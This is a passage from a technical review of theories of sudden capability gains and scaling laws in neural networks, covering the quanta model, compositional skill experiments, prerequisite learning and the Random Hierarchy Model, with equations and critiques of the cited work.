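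The versions appear with frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha = 0.4$. The most common version makes up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. They used either fresh data, with 20,000 examples per step for 200,000 steps, or fixed datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

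On each version, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average over all 500 versions fell smoothly. The same pattern appeared when the number of parameters or examples varied. Networks failed to learn a given version below a certain number and succeeded above it. The results for parameters were noisier, perhaps because the random starting weights affect which versions a small network learns.

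The exponents matched less well. The theory predicts that the loss falls with training steps as $S^{-0.29}$, but the measured loss fell as $S^{-0.45}$. One reason is that the network learned rare versions faster than expected, with the time to learn a version growing as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. Using this rule in the derivation changes the prediction only to $S^{-0.35}$. The finite number of versions may explain some of the remaining gap, since the loss reaches its floor once the network has learned all 500.

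With fixed datasets, the exponent was also well above the prediction for small values of $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues stopped each run when the test loss was lowest, and some versions would have been learned only later. When they counted those versions too, the number learned grew with the amount of data roughly as the theory predicts.

The plateau and the drop have a simple mathematical explanation in a solvable version of the task. Nam and colleagues (2024), in *An Exactly Solvable Model for Emergence and Scaling Laws in the Multitask Sparse Parity Problem*, replaced the network with a sum of ready-made skills. The strength $s_k$ of each skill is the product of two trainable weights. When both weights are small, each one slows the growth of the other. Apart from constants, a skill with use frequency $p_k$ then follows

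$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = 2p_k\,s_k(1-s_k), \qquad s_k(t) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{s_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2p_k t}}.$$

The skill's strength follows an S-shaped curve. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches 10 percent at $t = 2.4/p_k$ and 90 percent at $t = 4.6/p_k$, so most of the gain happens while the training time roughly doubles, for common and rare skills alike. With one fitted parameter, the solvable version reproduced the S-shaped gains of a real two-layer network on several skills. A skill can therefore appear suddenly even if its strength varies continuously between zero and one, as long as training passes quickly through the values in between.

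Both studies chose the power law for the frequencies themselves and made the skills separate, so neither tests whether text consists of such skills.

### Skills that wait their turn

The rare parity problems may have been learned early because of the optimizer, the rule that turns the training signal into changes to the weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parity problems, one a tenth as frequent as the other. If learning time were proportional to $1/p_k$, the rarer problem would have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just after the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

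Plain gradient descent adds up the signals from all skills, so the network makes slow progress on the rare skill from the start. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales the signal for each weight. An extreme version, SignGD, keeps only the sign and moves every weight by the same amount. If the common skill pushes a weight up with strength 10 and the rare skill pushes it down with strength 1, the weight moves up and the rare skill has no influence. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's push vanishes, and the rare skill moves the weight down at full speed.

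In the resulting Domino model, the network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time $t_0$. After $S$ steps it has learned $S/t_0$ skills, so the excess loss falls as $S^{-\alpha}$ instead of $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which makes the exponents for steps and parameters equal. A skill's frequency affects when it is learned only by determining how many more common skills come before it.

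Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 parity problems under several settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two models' predictions. Some settings also changed the exponent for parameters, which, in the original theory, depends only on the data.

The derivation of the Domino model assumes that each skill is far more common than the next. A power law satisfies this only for the most common skills. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the 100th skill is only 1.4 percent more common than the 101st, so neither could keep the other from being learned at the same time. Liu and colleagues' simulations also showed a clear Domino effect only for steep power laws and the first few skills. The model is best read as the opposite extreme to the assumption that every skill is learned at its own pace.

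### Which tasks should jump

Predicting a token in real text often takes more than one piece of knowledge. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if several quanta each improve the prediction a little. All the parity problems are monogenic.

A task should improve abruptly if it depends on one quantum, or on several with similar use frequencies, and gradually if its quanta have widely different frequencies. For example, suppose a task depends on ten quanta, each needing 1,000 examples and each adding ten points to the score. If their use frequencies range from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, the score climbs from 0 to 100 as the data grows from 10 million to 1 billion tokens. If they range only from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-5}$, the same climb happens between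 50 and 100 million tokens. This assumes that every quantum helps by itself, which is not true of a task whose score stays at 0 until the network has all ten skills.

Michaud and colleagues looked for both kinds of token in the Pythia language models. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, which would make them polygenic. On some, it dropped at a single size. But they had only one training run per size, and they note that some of the sharp drops could be noise. Repeating the runs with different seeds would show whether the drops remain when the losses are averaged.

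The two labels also make the account hard to refute. It explains a sharp curve by one quantum and a smooth curve by many, so almost any curve fits. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. To test that assumption, a researcher would need to identify the quanta behind a task before seeing its curve.

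If that were possible, a developer could forecast a new ability by estimating how often the skill helps to predict the training text, then calculating how much data it needs. Under the percolation account, a forecast would instead require a count of the links between concepts. The two accounts also give different explanations for many tasks improving together. In the percolation account, the tasks share a structure. In the quanta account, tasks improve together only if they all use the same quantum or if their separate quanta happen to have similar frequencies.

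### Do the exponents fit language models?

For language models, the account makes a prediction without knowing a single quantum. The exponent for parameters determines the exponent for data:

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}.$$

Kaplan and colleagues measured $\alpha_N = 0.076$, from which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.071. They measured a data exponent of 0.095, which is larger than $\alpha_N$, although the theory requires it to be smaller.

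The fit looked better for Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2022. Liu and colleagues report that its developers found exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, the latter close to the predicted 0.25. A later replication using the same data put the data exponent at 0.37, which is far from the quanta prediction and near the Domino model's 0.34.

| Fit | Parameters, measured | Data, quanta prediction | Data, Domino prediction | Data, measured |
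|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, replication | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

The Pythia figures come from Michaud and colleagues, who measured the loss over training steps rather than across separate datasets. The measured exponents for Pythia are below both predictions, whereas in the parity experiment the exponent for steps was above the quanta prediction. A correction for the optimizer can't fix both errors, because it only makes the predicted curve steeper.

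The values of $\alpha$ themselves differ by more than a factor of four, partly because the Chinchilla equation includes a floor on the loss and the equation of Kaplan and colleagues does not. The quanta theory concerns the loss above the floor, so the Chinchilla fits are the more suitable test, but their exponents depend on where the fit places the floor. Halving the excess loss takes about 8 times as many quanta if $\alpha = 0.34$, and about 9,000 times as many if $\alpha = 0.076$.

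Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory. They also tried to find quanta in a small language model by grouping tokens on which the model seemed to use the same mechanism. The group sizes were roughly compatible with the expected power law, but the uncertainty was large.

### Where the power law might come from

The quanta account assumes that how often skills are used follows a power law, and from this derives a power law in the loss. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to derive the first power law as well, using percolation. Lubana and colleagues also use percolation, but their links are between concepts and form as the network trains, while Brill's are in the data before training begins.

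Brill's model represents every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, where similar inputs are neighbours. Two neighbours are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both. A cluster of linked points is then a set of inputs that one function can handle, and Brill identifies each such function with a quantum. He treats the pattern of links as random because a general-purpose learner has no advance knowledge of the task.

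If there are many links, one giant cluster dominates, and learning amounts to fitting a single complicated function. Near the percolation threshold, there are clusters of all sizes. In standard percolation theory, the number of clusters with $s$ points is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$ for a grid with at least six dimensions. The probability that a random point belongs to a cluster of size $s$ is then proportional to $s \cdot s^{-5/2} = s^{-3/2}$. Summing over all larger sizes, the probability that it belongs to a cluster of at least $s$ points is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$. Brill takes this second probability to be proportional to the cluster's rank $k$, so $s \propto k^{-2}$. The use frequencies would then fall as $k^{-2}$, which means $\alpha = 1$.

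The ranking step looks mistaken. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, and that number falls as $s^{-3/2}$, not $s^{-1/2}$. The size of the $k$-th largest cluster would then fall only as $k^{-2/3}$. The quanta derivation requires frequencies that fall faster than $k^{-1}$, so the scaling law would no longer follow. Brill's simulations matched his predictions well, but they can't show whether the ranking step is correct, because he grew each cluster from its own starting point, which produces the $k^{-2}$ ranking by itself.

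Even with $\alpha = 1$, the predictions match language models only loosely. The predicted data exponent is 0.5, above both Chinchilla estimates, which Brill takes to suggest that more efficient learning may be possible. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if every parameter counts as an independent adjustable quantity, but 0.387 if the number of such quantities grows with the width of the network. The second figure is close to the measured 0.34, but the theory doesn't determine which conversion is right.

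Brill's theory also weakens the connection between discrete skills and sudden gains, because a network can learn a cluster's function gradually by approximating it more and more closely. In the simulations, the clusters were completely separate, but progress on each one was still mostly gradual. A simple predictor that copied the answer of the nearest known example began to improve on a cluster after between 1 and about 20 examples. From then on, its error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error took four times the data.

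### Repeated data

Developers may run short of new text before they run short of computing power, and then have to train on the same text many times. The quanta account makes a distinctive prediction for this case. Parameters and data each set a limit on the number of quanta, and the lower limit applies:

$$n = \min\left(\frac{N}{C},\; \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}\right),$$

where $D$ now counts only unique tokens. Suppose that a dataset contains enough examples for 2,000 quanta. A network with room for 1,000 gains nothing from more text, while one with room for 10,000 does. The usual Chinchilla equation adds separate terms for parameters and data, $L = E + A N^{-\alpha_N} + B D^{-\alpha_D}$, which means that more text helps every network equally.

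In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such equations using language models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of unique text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned the training to limit overfitting. Having less text reduced performance more in larger models, contrary to the Chinchilla equation and in the direction that the quanta account predicts.

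They then proposed an equation, SoftQ, based on an essay by Michaud (2026) that also explains scaling by the learning of skills. SoftQ replaces the strict limit with a soft one, so parameters and data can matter at the same time. It described the results better than the Chinchilla equation and the quanta law from Michaud's essay, both on the models used for fitting and on others. The ranking was the same on an independent set of results.

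This is evidence that model size and data limit the same thing, but not that it comes in discrete pieces, because a network that gradually improved a single function could show the same interaction. The softening also addresses a weakness that Michaud and colleagues pointed out in 2023. In real training, larger networks learn more from the same data, so extra parameters can partly make up for missing text. A strict limit does not allow for this.

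## Tasks that need several skills at once

In the quanta account, each skill lowers the loss as soon as the network has learned it. Many tests, however, give no partial credit. To add 478 and 356, a model has to add three pairs of digits and carry twice, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. An ability with several components could therefore appear abruptly even if every component improves gradually.

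### The product formula

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps and that the network gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$. If errors in different steps are independent, it gets the whole task right with probability

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i,$$

which is $p^n$ if all the steps are equally hard. With ten steps, raising each from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the whole from 0.11 to 0.60. An equally large improvement from 0.50 to 0.65 raises it only from 0.001 to 0.013, which is hard to see on a plot. Critics of emergence read the same product as an effect of strict scoring.

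The result changes a great deal if the errors are not independent. Suppose a task has ten steps and the network gets each step right with probability 0.95. If it makes all its errors on the same hard questions, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95, and the composite ability improves no more abruptly than its components. If no two errors ever fall on the same question, the network completes the task only half the time.

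When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines how often the whole task succeeds. If nine steps are almost perfect and the tenth succeeds 10 percent of the time, the whole task also succeeds about 10 percent of the time, and its curve is nearly the same as the tenth step's. Any jump must then come from that step, and multiplying the steps' success rates doesn't explain it.

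Shortcuts raise a network's score before it can perform the component skills reliably. On a ten-step task with four answer options, a network that guesses at random after every error would score 0.33 when each step is 80% accurate and 0.70 when each step is 95% accurate. A network that has memorised the common answers might show hardly any jump in score.

The formula also leaves out failures that occur where steps connect. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents long chains of tasks, a later step can reject a result even though the agent copied it correctly from an earlier one. In one environment, the rejection rate for correctly copied results rose from 3.4 to 16.5 percent as the workload grew. The product is therefore useful mainly as a baseline, as in *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark that compares a robot's success rate on combined tasks with the product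 of its success rates on mental and physical tasks.

### Shapes, colours and sizes

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) looks for this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image shows a circle or triangle that is red or blue and large or small. The eight combinations form a cube-shaped concept graph, with a link between any two that differ in exactly one attribute. The concept distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ.

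The training set had 5,000 images from four combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one attribute. (The paper in one place calls the small circle blue, which contradicts its own labels.) Three of the unseen combinations were at distance 1 from the training set, and the small blue triangle was at distance 2. After every epoch, the network generated 50 images of each combination. Classifiers then checked the shape, colour and size, and an image counted as correct only if all three matched.

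By epoch 4, the network drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but its objects stayed mostly red until about epoch 10. It learned to draw the unseen blue objects at concept distance 1 around epoch 20, and suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle around epoch 40. An additive score, which gives credit for each correct attribute, rose smoothly, so it did not show this sudden change. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth attribute, the network again learned combinations in order of concept distance. The order held only partly for photographs of faces, where the network learned one unseen combination before those in the training set.

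Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden gain with a small formula. If a network has probability $q$ of learning each component in any given training step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all $n$ components after $t$ steps is

$$P_n(t) = \left(1-(1-q)^t\right)^n.$$

The curve for a larger $n$ looks sharper mostly because it starts later. For small $q$, the probability for a single component climbs from 10 to 90 percent between $0.1/q$ and $2.3/q$ steps. For ten components, the same climb lasts from $1.6/q$ to $4.6/q$, which is slightly longer. The climb looks steep only compared with the wait before it, or on a logarithmic axis. However, these curves are averages over many runs. In a single run, the composite ability would switch on the moment the network learned the last component.

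The experiment only partly fits this explanation. For the small blue triangle, shape and size improved early and colour came last, so the final jump was mostly in colour. The formula also assumes that once the network has learned a component, it can use it in every combination. But this network could draw some unseen blue objects at epoch 20 and needed another 20 epochs to make a small triangle blue. The assumption that the network never loses what it has learned is also doubtful. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) predicts that the error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again, and confirms this in diffusion models.

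In a follow-up experiment, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on three combinations of colour and size, then asked for the fourth, a small blue circle. Ordinary prompts worked only after about 8,000 steps, and only in some of the five runs. But after about 6,000 steps, the researchers could get the right image in every run, either by adding the direction for "blue" to the network's internal vectors or by exaggerating the colour values in the prompt. Part of the delay therefore came from connecting the prompt to an ability the network already had, and the product formula does not include this step.

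The training data can also block a combination altogether. In another of Okawa and colleagues' training sets, the only small objects were triangles, judging by the labels. When asked for small circles, the network drew small triangles. It had learned a rule that fit all its training images without separating size from shape. Further training on small circles made it forget combinations it had learned earlier.

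### Combinations that training never showed

The cube has only eight corners, but language has too many combinations of skills for any training set to include them all. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that a language model can still become competent at most of them.

The skill graph links each passage of text to the skills needed to understand it. Each passage needs $k$ skills, drawn at random, and a model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the passages that need it.

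Examples such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" show the connection with the loss. A human reader knows that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that gives each reading a probability of one half incurs 0.69 nats of avoidable loss when it has to choose between them. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on multiple-choice questions about the passages closely tracks its excess loss.

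They count a passage as failed if the model's total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. With an average loss of $\delta$, the model can fail at most a share $\theta = 2\delta$ of the passages. These failures could still ruin particular skills if they all fell on the same ones. Random links rule out the worst cases. Whichever passages the model fails, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the skills have a failure rate of at most $\beta\theta$, provided that

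$$k\theta\, D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha) > H(\theta).$$

Here $H(\theta) = -\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$, and $D(x\,\|\,\alpha) = x\log\frac{x}{\alpha}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-\alpha}$. The right side reflects how many sets of failed passages are possible, and the left side reflects how unlikely any one set is to involve the same skills too often. For example, if each passage needs eight skills and the model fails 5 percent of passages, at least 80 percent of the skills have a failure rate of at most about 17 percent.

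To extend this to combinations of $m$ skills, Arora and Goyal join $m$ random passages into a longer one. The longer passage uses $mk$ skills, which they regroup into $k$ random combinations of $m$ skills each. The model fails on the longer passage if it fails on any part, so its failure rate is at most $m$ times the rate for a single passage. Lowering the loss from $\delta$ to $\delta/m$ offsets this increase, so the model has the same guarantee for combinations of $m$ skills as it had for single skills at loss $\delta$.

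Under the Chinchilla scaling law, ten times the parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss, so each tenfold increase doubles the number of skills the model can combine. Arora and Goyal give the example of a model good at 10,000 single skills after training on $10^{10}$ tokens. A larger model trained on $10^{13}$ tokens would be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are more than $10^{27}$ such combinations, so the model can't have seen most of them in training.

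The argument doesn't require a training example of each combination of skills, because it starts from the loss on new text. New text regularly combines skills in ways that the training text did not, so a model that predicts it well must already handle new combinations. The generalisation therefore comes from the scaling law, and the graph only shows that the remaining failures can't be frequent in too many combinations.

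This last step depends on the assumption that skills are mixed at random. If poems hardly ever deal with tax law, a low average loss is little evidence that a model can explain tax law in verse. The multiple-choice assumption also matters, because otherwise a falling loss need not mean better understanding. Arora and Goyal don't define what combining skills involves, and they count a failed passage against every skill it needs. They illustrate the idea with a chatbot conversation and leave a thorough test to future work.

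Arora and Goyal's theory also predicts no sudden jump. They prefer the term "slow emergence", since competence on most tasks improves gradually with scale. Their result differs from the product formula partly because of how they define competence. A passage that tests one skill also requires $k-1$ others, so the score for a single skill already reflects the difficulty of using several at once.

### Prerequisites

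In the models described so far, each component could improve independently, but some skills may be impractical to learn until the network has learned others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* by adding composite problems to the parity task from the quanta experiments. Their networks learned four basic problems, each a parity over four positions. The composite problem is the parity of all 16 of these positions, out of 64 in total.

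When the training data contained the four basic problems and the composite one in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite problem within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When it contained only the composite problem, none of the 40 did, although they saw at least as many examples of it. Those examples fully determine the 16 positions, but a network that has found 15 of them still does no better than a coin toss, so it gets almost no signal that it is close. When the data also includes the basic problems, a network can find four positions at a time and then combine the four results.

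Depth helped, which fits this explanation. Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite problem, and they took much longer than those with two. But networks with a single hidden layer still did better with the broad data than with the narrow data, so the benefit of broad data can't come only from reusing results from an earlier layer. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that narrow training works well in many real domains.

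A network could also learn a composite problem last simply because it is harder. Liu and colleagues tested this with two parities of two digits each and a third parity over all four digits. The network began to learn the third as soon as it had mastered the other two. When they replaced the third with an equally hard parity over four unrelated digits, learning started much later, which suggests that the network had used the first two parities to learn the original third.

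Liu and colleagues describe the dependence by multiplying the learning speed of the third skill by

$$B = s_1^{\gamma}\,s_2^{\gamma},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the levels of its prerequisites, from 0 to 1. The product now controls how fast the network learns, whereas in the product formula it gives the score. (The paper prints $\gamma = 0.01$, but then $B$ is already 0.91 when both prerequisites are only 1 percent learned. A real delay requires a larger exponent.)

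Prerequisites change the quanta account's prediction of when a skill will be learned, which is based on how often the skill is used. If a skill depends on another that is a hundred times rarer, learning it takes about a hundred times as long as its own frequency suggests. Examples of the composite skill contain some evidence about the rarer one, but in the parity experiment that evidence was nearly useless by itself. Adding more text that uses the composite skill would then do little to bring the gain forward, while a modest amount of text that uses the missing prerequisite could bring it forward a great deal.

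Without its prerequisites, a task can quickly become harder to learn as it combines more steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies functions built by applying $k$ operations in a row. It proves that without easier examples, a broad class of learning methods, used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs either computation or data that grows exponentially with $k$.

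Performance on a task that needs several skills doesn't always jump suddenly. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models* (2024) arranges skills in levels, with each skill requiring others from lower levels, and uses a random graph to model which skills the network can combine. The ability to combine skills at one level appears abruptly when a large cluster forms in the graph. The score on a task that draws on several levels averages over several of these transitions, so it rises more smoothly.

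## Nested rules: the Random Hierarchy Model

A task that applies many operations in a row can be impractical to learn from finished examples alone. Yet image classifiers learn to recognise faces from labelled pictures, although nobody tells them which edges form an eye or which parts form a face. To find out how many examples such learning takes, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built a toy model, the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. The model generates strings of symbols from nested production rules, and a network is trained only on the finished strings and their labels. The network's error on new strings stays high until the training set reaches a certain size, then falls to almost zero. The number of examples required follows from the production rules, whereas it is a free parameter in the quanta account.

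### Generating a string

The model is a context-free grammar with five parameters:

- $n_c$ is the number of classes, which are the labels at the top of the hierarchy.
- $L$ is the number of levels of rules.
- $s$ is the number of symbols that replace each symbol.
- $m$ is the number of rules for each symbol, all equally likely.
- $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level below the classes.

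The rules are chosen at random before training starts and then stay fixed. Each sequence of $s$ symbols can come from only one symbol on the level above, so every string has exactly one label. This limits the number of rules, because each of the $v$ symbols has $m$ sequences of its own and only $v^s$ sequences exist.

For example, here is a grammar with two classes, two levels and three rules per symbol:

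| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| red (class) | XX, XY, YX |
| blue (class) | XZ, YZ, ZY |
| X | aa, ab, bc |
| Y | ba, bb, ca |
| Z | ac, cb, cc |

To generate a string, we pick a class, such as red, and one of its rules, such as the one that gives YX. We then replace Y with one of its pairs, such as ca, and X with one of its pairs, such as ab. This gives the string "caab" with the label red. The network's training data includes the string and its label, but not the intermediate YX.

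Cagnetta and colleagues call the sequences that one symbol can produce synonyms, because exchanging them never changes the label. Replacing ca with its synonym ba gives "baab", which is also red. Replacing ca with cb gives a string that belongs to neither class, because neither class can produce ZX.

There are 27 red strings, since the class and the two symbols below it each have three possible replacements. In general, a string has length $d = s^L$, and producing it takes $1 + s + \dots + s^{L-1} = (d-1)/(s-1)$ such choices. The total number of strings is therefore

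$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}.$$

### Finding synonyms by counting

The labels are enough to work out which pairs are synonyms. In the small grammar, nine strings start with aa, and six of them are red. The same is true of ab and bc. Half of the strings that start with ba, bb or ca are red, and none of the strings that start with ac, cb or cc are. Someone who didn't know the rules could use these proportions to sort the nine pairs into three groups, which are exactly the synonyms of X, Y and Z.

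Replacing each pair with the name of its group leaves only six strings of two symbols, three for each class. In a grammar with more levels, repeating this step removes one level at a time until only the label is left.

A neural network doesn't count explicitly, but gradient descent can do something equivalent. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a small network that receives only the first sequence of each string. After one training step, its internal response to a sequence $\mu$ has changed by a weighted sum, over the classes $\alpha$, of

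$$\frac{N(\mu,\alpha)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\,\frac{N(\mu)}{P}.$$

Of the $P$ training examples, $N(\mu)$ start with $\mu$, and $N(\mu,\alpha)$ of those belong to class $\alpha$. With enough data, synonyms have the same counts relative to $P$, so the network responds to them the same way.

To check that learning depends on these differences in frequency, Cagnetta and colleagues built grammars without them, in which every sequence, at every level, was equally common in all classes. Even deep networks whose layers matched the grammar did little better than guessing, in some cases after training on more than 90 percent of all possible strings. A parity problem is the special case of these grammars with $m = v = n_c = 2$, so the result fits Michaud and colleagues' finding that networks could not learn the composite parity problem on its own.

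### Signal and sampling noise

In a small training set, chance makes synonyms look different from each other. The network can group synonyms only when the true differences between non-synonyms (the signal) are larger than these chance differences (the noise).

To estimate the signal, fix a class and a position at the bottom of the hierarchy. Getting from the class to the sequence at that position takes $L$ choices among $m$ rules, so there are $m^L$ paths. They lead to $mv$ possible sequences, which makes $m^L/(mv)$ paths per sequence on average. Because the rules are random, some sequences have more paths than others. If the paths were independent, the typical deviation would be the square root of the average, so relative to the average it would be

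$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Adding levels weakens the signal, because a larger number of random paths averages out more evenly.

The noise follows from the same square-root rule. A training set of $P$ examples contains, on average, $P/(n_c m v)$ examples with a given class and a given sequence, so the relative error of such a count is

$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

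Signal and noise are equal when

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L.$$

The number of symbols, $v$, cancels out. The paths are not fully independent, but Cagnetta and colleagues' longer calculation gives the same result when $m$ and $n_c$ are large.

Take a grammar with 16 classes, 16 symbols per level, four rules per symbol and two symbols per rule:

| Levels | String length | Possible strings | Examples needed |
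|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 262,144 | about 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ | about 4,096 |

With four levels, 4,096 examples contain each combination of class and bottom pair about four times on average. Chance typically changes such a count by two, or 50 percent, which is about as much as the true frequencies vary. Because each symbol has only four rules, the formula gives only an order of magnitude.

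Adding the fourth level multiplies the number of possible strings by 65,536 but the number of required examples only by four. The share of strings needed for training falls from one in 256 to about one in four million. The number of required examples grows exponentially with the number of levels, but so does the string length $d$, so the requirement grows only as a power law in the length, $P^* \approx n_c\, d^{\ln m/\ln s}$. In this example, doubling the length quadruples the number of required examples.

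Even this is more data than the task requires. The derivation compares one class frequency at a time, while a clustering algorithm can compare the frequencies in all classes at once. Cagnetta and colleagues show that clustering can find the synonyms with about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, which is a quarter as many if there are 16 classes. Their experiments with a network that alternated gradient steps and clustering support this result. The threshold for ordinary training therefore depends on the learning method as well as the grammar.

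### Deep and shallow networks

The main experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. Each filter covered one group of $s$ symbols, and the networks had $L+1$ layers, so their structure matched the grammar. Cagnetta and colleagues trained them on training sets of different sizes and averaged the results over ten random grammars and starting weights. They defined $P^*$ as the size of the smallest training set that reduced the test error to a tenth of the error from random guessing.

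The measured thresholds agreed closely with $n_c m^L$ across different numbers of classes, rules, symbols and levels. Fully connected networks, which don't have the groups built into their architecture, also learned the task if they were deep enough. With two symbols per rule, they needed about $2^L$ times as much data, a factor of 16 for four levels.

Networks with a single hidden layer learned the task only after training on a sizeable share of all possible strings. For the four-level example, that would mean billions of strings instead of thousands. However, Cagnetta and colleagues tested these shallow networks only on grammars with two levels and $m = n_c = v$. Such grammars have $v^4$ strings in total, and the prediction for deep networks is $v^3$, so the experiment confirms the trend over a much smaller gap than in the four-level example.

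To learn from a small share of the strings, even a deep network has to form new features that treat synonyms alike. In the lazy regime, a very wide network fits the data while its internal features hardly change. Deep networks whose structure matched the grammar still made errors in this regime, even when the training set contained nearly all strings.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured this directly. They replaced all sequences at one level with random synonyms and recorded how much the activity $f$ in one layer of the network changed:

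$$S = \frac{\langle \|f(x) - f(x')\|^2 \rangle}{\langle \|f(x) - f(y)\|^2 \rangle}.$$

Here $x'$ is the string $x$ with synonyms exchanged, $y$ is an unrelated string, and the brackets denote averages. A value of 1 means exchanging synonyms changes the activity as much as switching to an unrelated string, and 0 means exchanging them doesn't change it.

The sensitivity fell at the same training-set size as the test error. In a grammar with three levels, the network became insensitive to synonyms at all three levels together, with the higher levels represented in later layers. The derivation suggests that this happens because grouping the bottom sequences requires the most data and leaves a grammar with one level fewer. In the four-level example, the bottom level takes about 4,096 examples, while the levels above would take only 1,024, 256 and 64. A network with enough data for the bottom level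 has more than enough for the rest, so the whole task becomes learnable at once.

### How sharp the transition is

The error curve is S-shaped when plotted against dataset size, not training time. Each network was trained until it fitted its examples almost perfectly, so a network given fewer examples than the threshold memorises its training set but still fails on new strings. Such a gap between training and test performance is unusual in large-scale language-model training.

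When Cagnetta and colleagues divided the dataset size by $n_c m^L$, the sensitivity curves for different grammars lay on top of each other. The transition therefore spans about the same factor of data in small and large grammars, and doesn't become a vertical jump as the task gets bigger. The derivation gives a rough estimate of this factor. The ratio of noise to signal is $\sqrt{P^*/P}$, so it falls from 2 to 1/2 as the dataset grows sixteenfold, from about 1,000 to 16,000 examples in the four-level example. The gain looks abrupt mainly because it occupies a small part of a very wide range of dataset sizes.

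Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the threshold for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, they got between 1,000 and 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody knows how many levels or synonyms photographs have. With two to four levels instead of three, the same formula gives between 250 and about 500,000 images, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

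### Symbols that can move

A face in a photograph is still a face if an eye shifts by a few pixels. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, allowed for such shifts in the model by inserting blanks. Each symbol that carries information sits at a random position in a block of $s_0 + 1$ positions, and the other $s_0$ are blank. At the next level, blanks produce only more blanks. With four levels, two symbols per rule and $s_0 = 1$, a string has 256 positions, but only 16 of them carry information.

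The number of examples required depends on whether the network reuses its weights. For convolutional networks, which do, the experiments gave

$$P^* \propto (s_0+1)^2\, n_c\, m^L.$$

For networks that learn separate weights for every position, the factor was $(s_0+1)^L$ instead, along with a term that depends on $s$ and $L$. The factor $(s_0+1)^L$ arises because a given input position contains information in only a fraction $(s_0+1)^{-L}$ of the strings, so learning a weight attached to that position takes correspondingly more data. Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the exponent for convolutional networks is 2.

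The networks became insensitive to exchanged synonyms and to shifted symbols at the same dataset size at which they learned the task. This held for several architectures, including standard image classifiers. All versions of a feature, whether they differ in wording or in position, have the same relation to the label, so the network can group them in one step. Lubana and colleagues expect such simultaneous improvements when a network learns a regularity of the data, and in this model the calculation also shows why they coincide.

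The result may explain why networks with lower test error on CIFAR-10 also tend to be less sensitive to small deformations of the image. The model predicts that good networks should be insensitive to synonyms too. Tomasini and Wyart could not test this on photographs because they had no way to swap the visual equivalent of synonyms. They suggest using image generators to make the swaps, or testing language models on actual synonyms.

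### Generating strings, one level at a time

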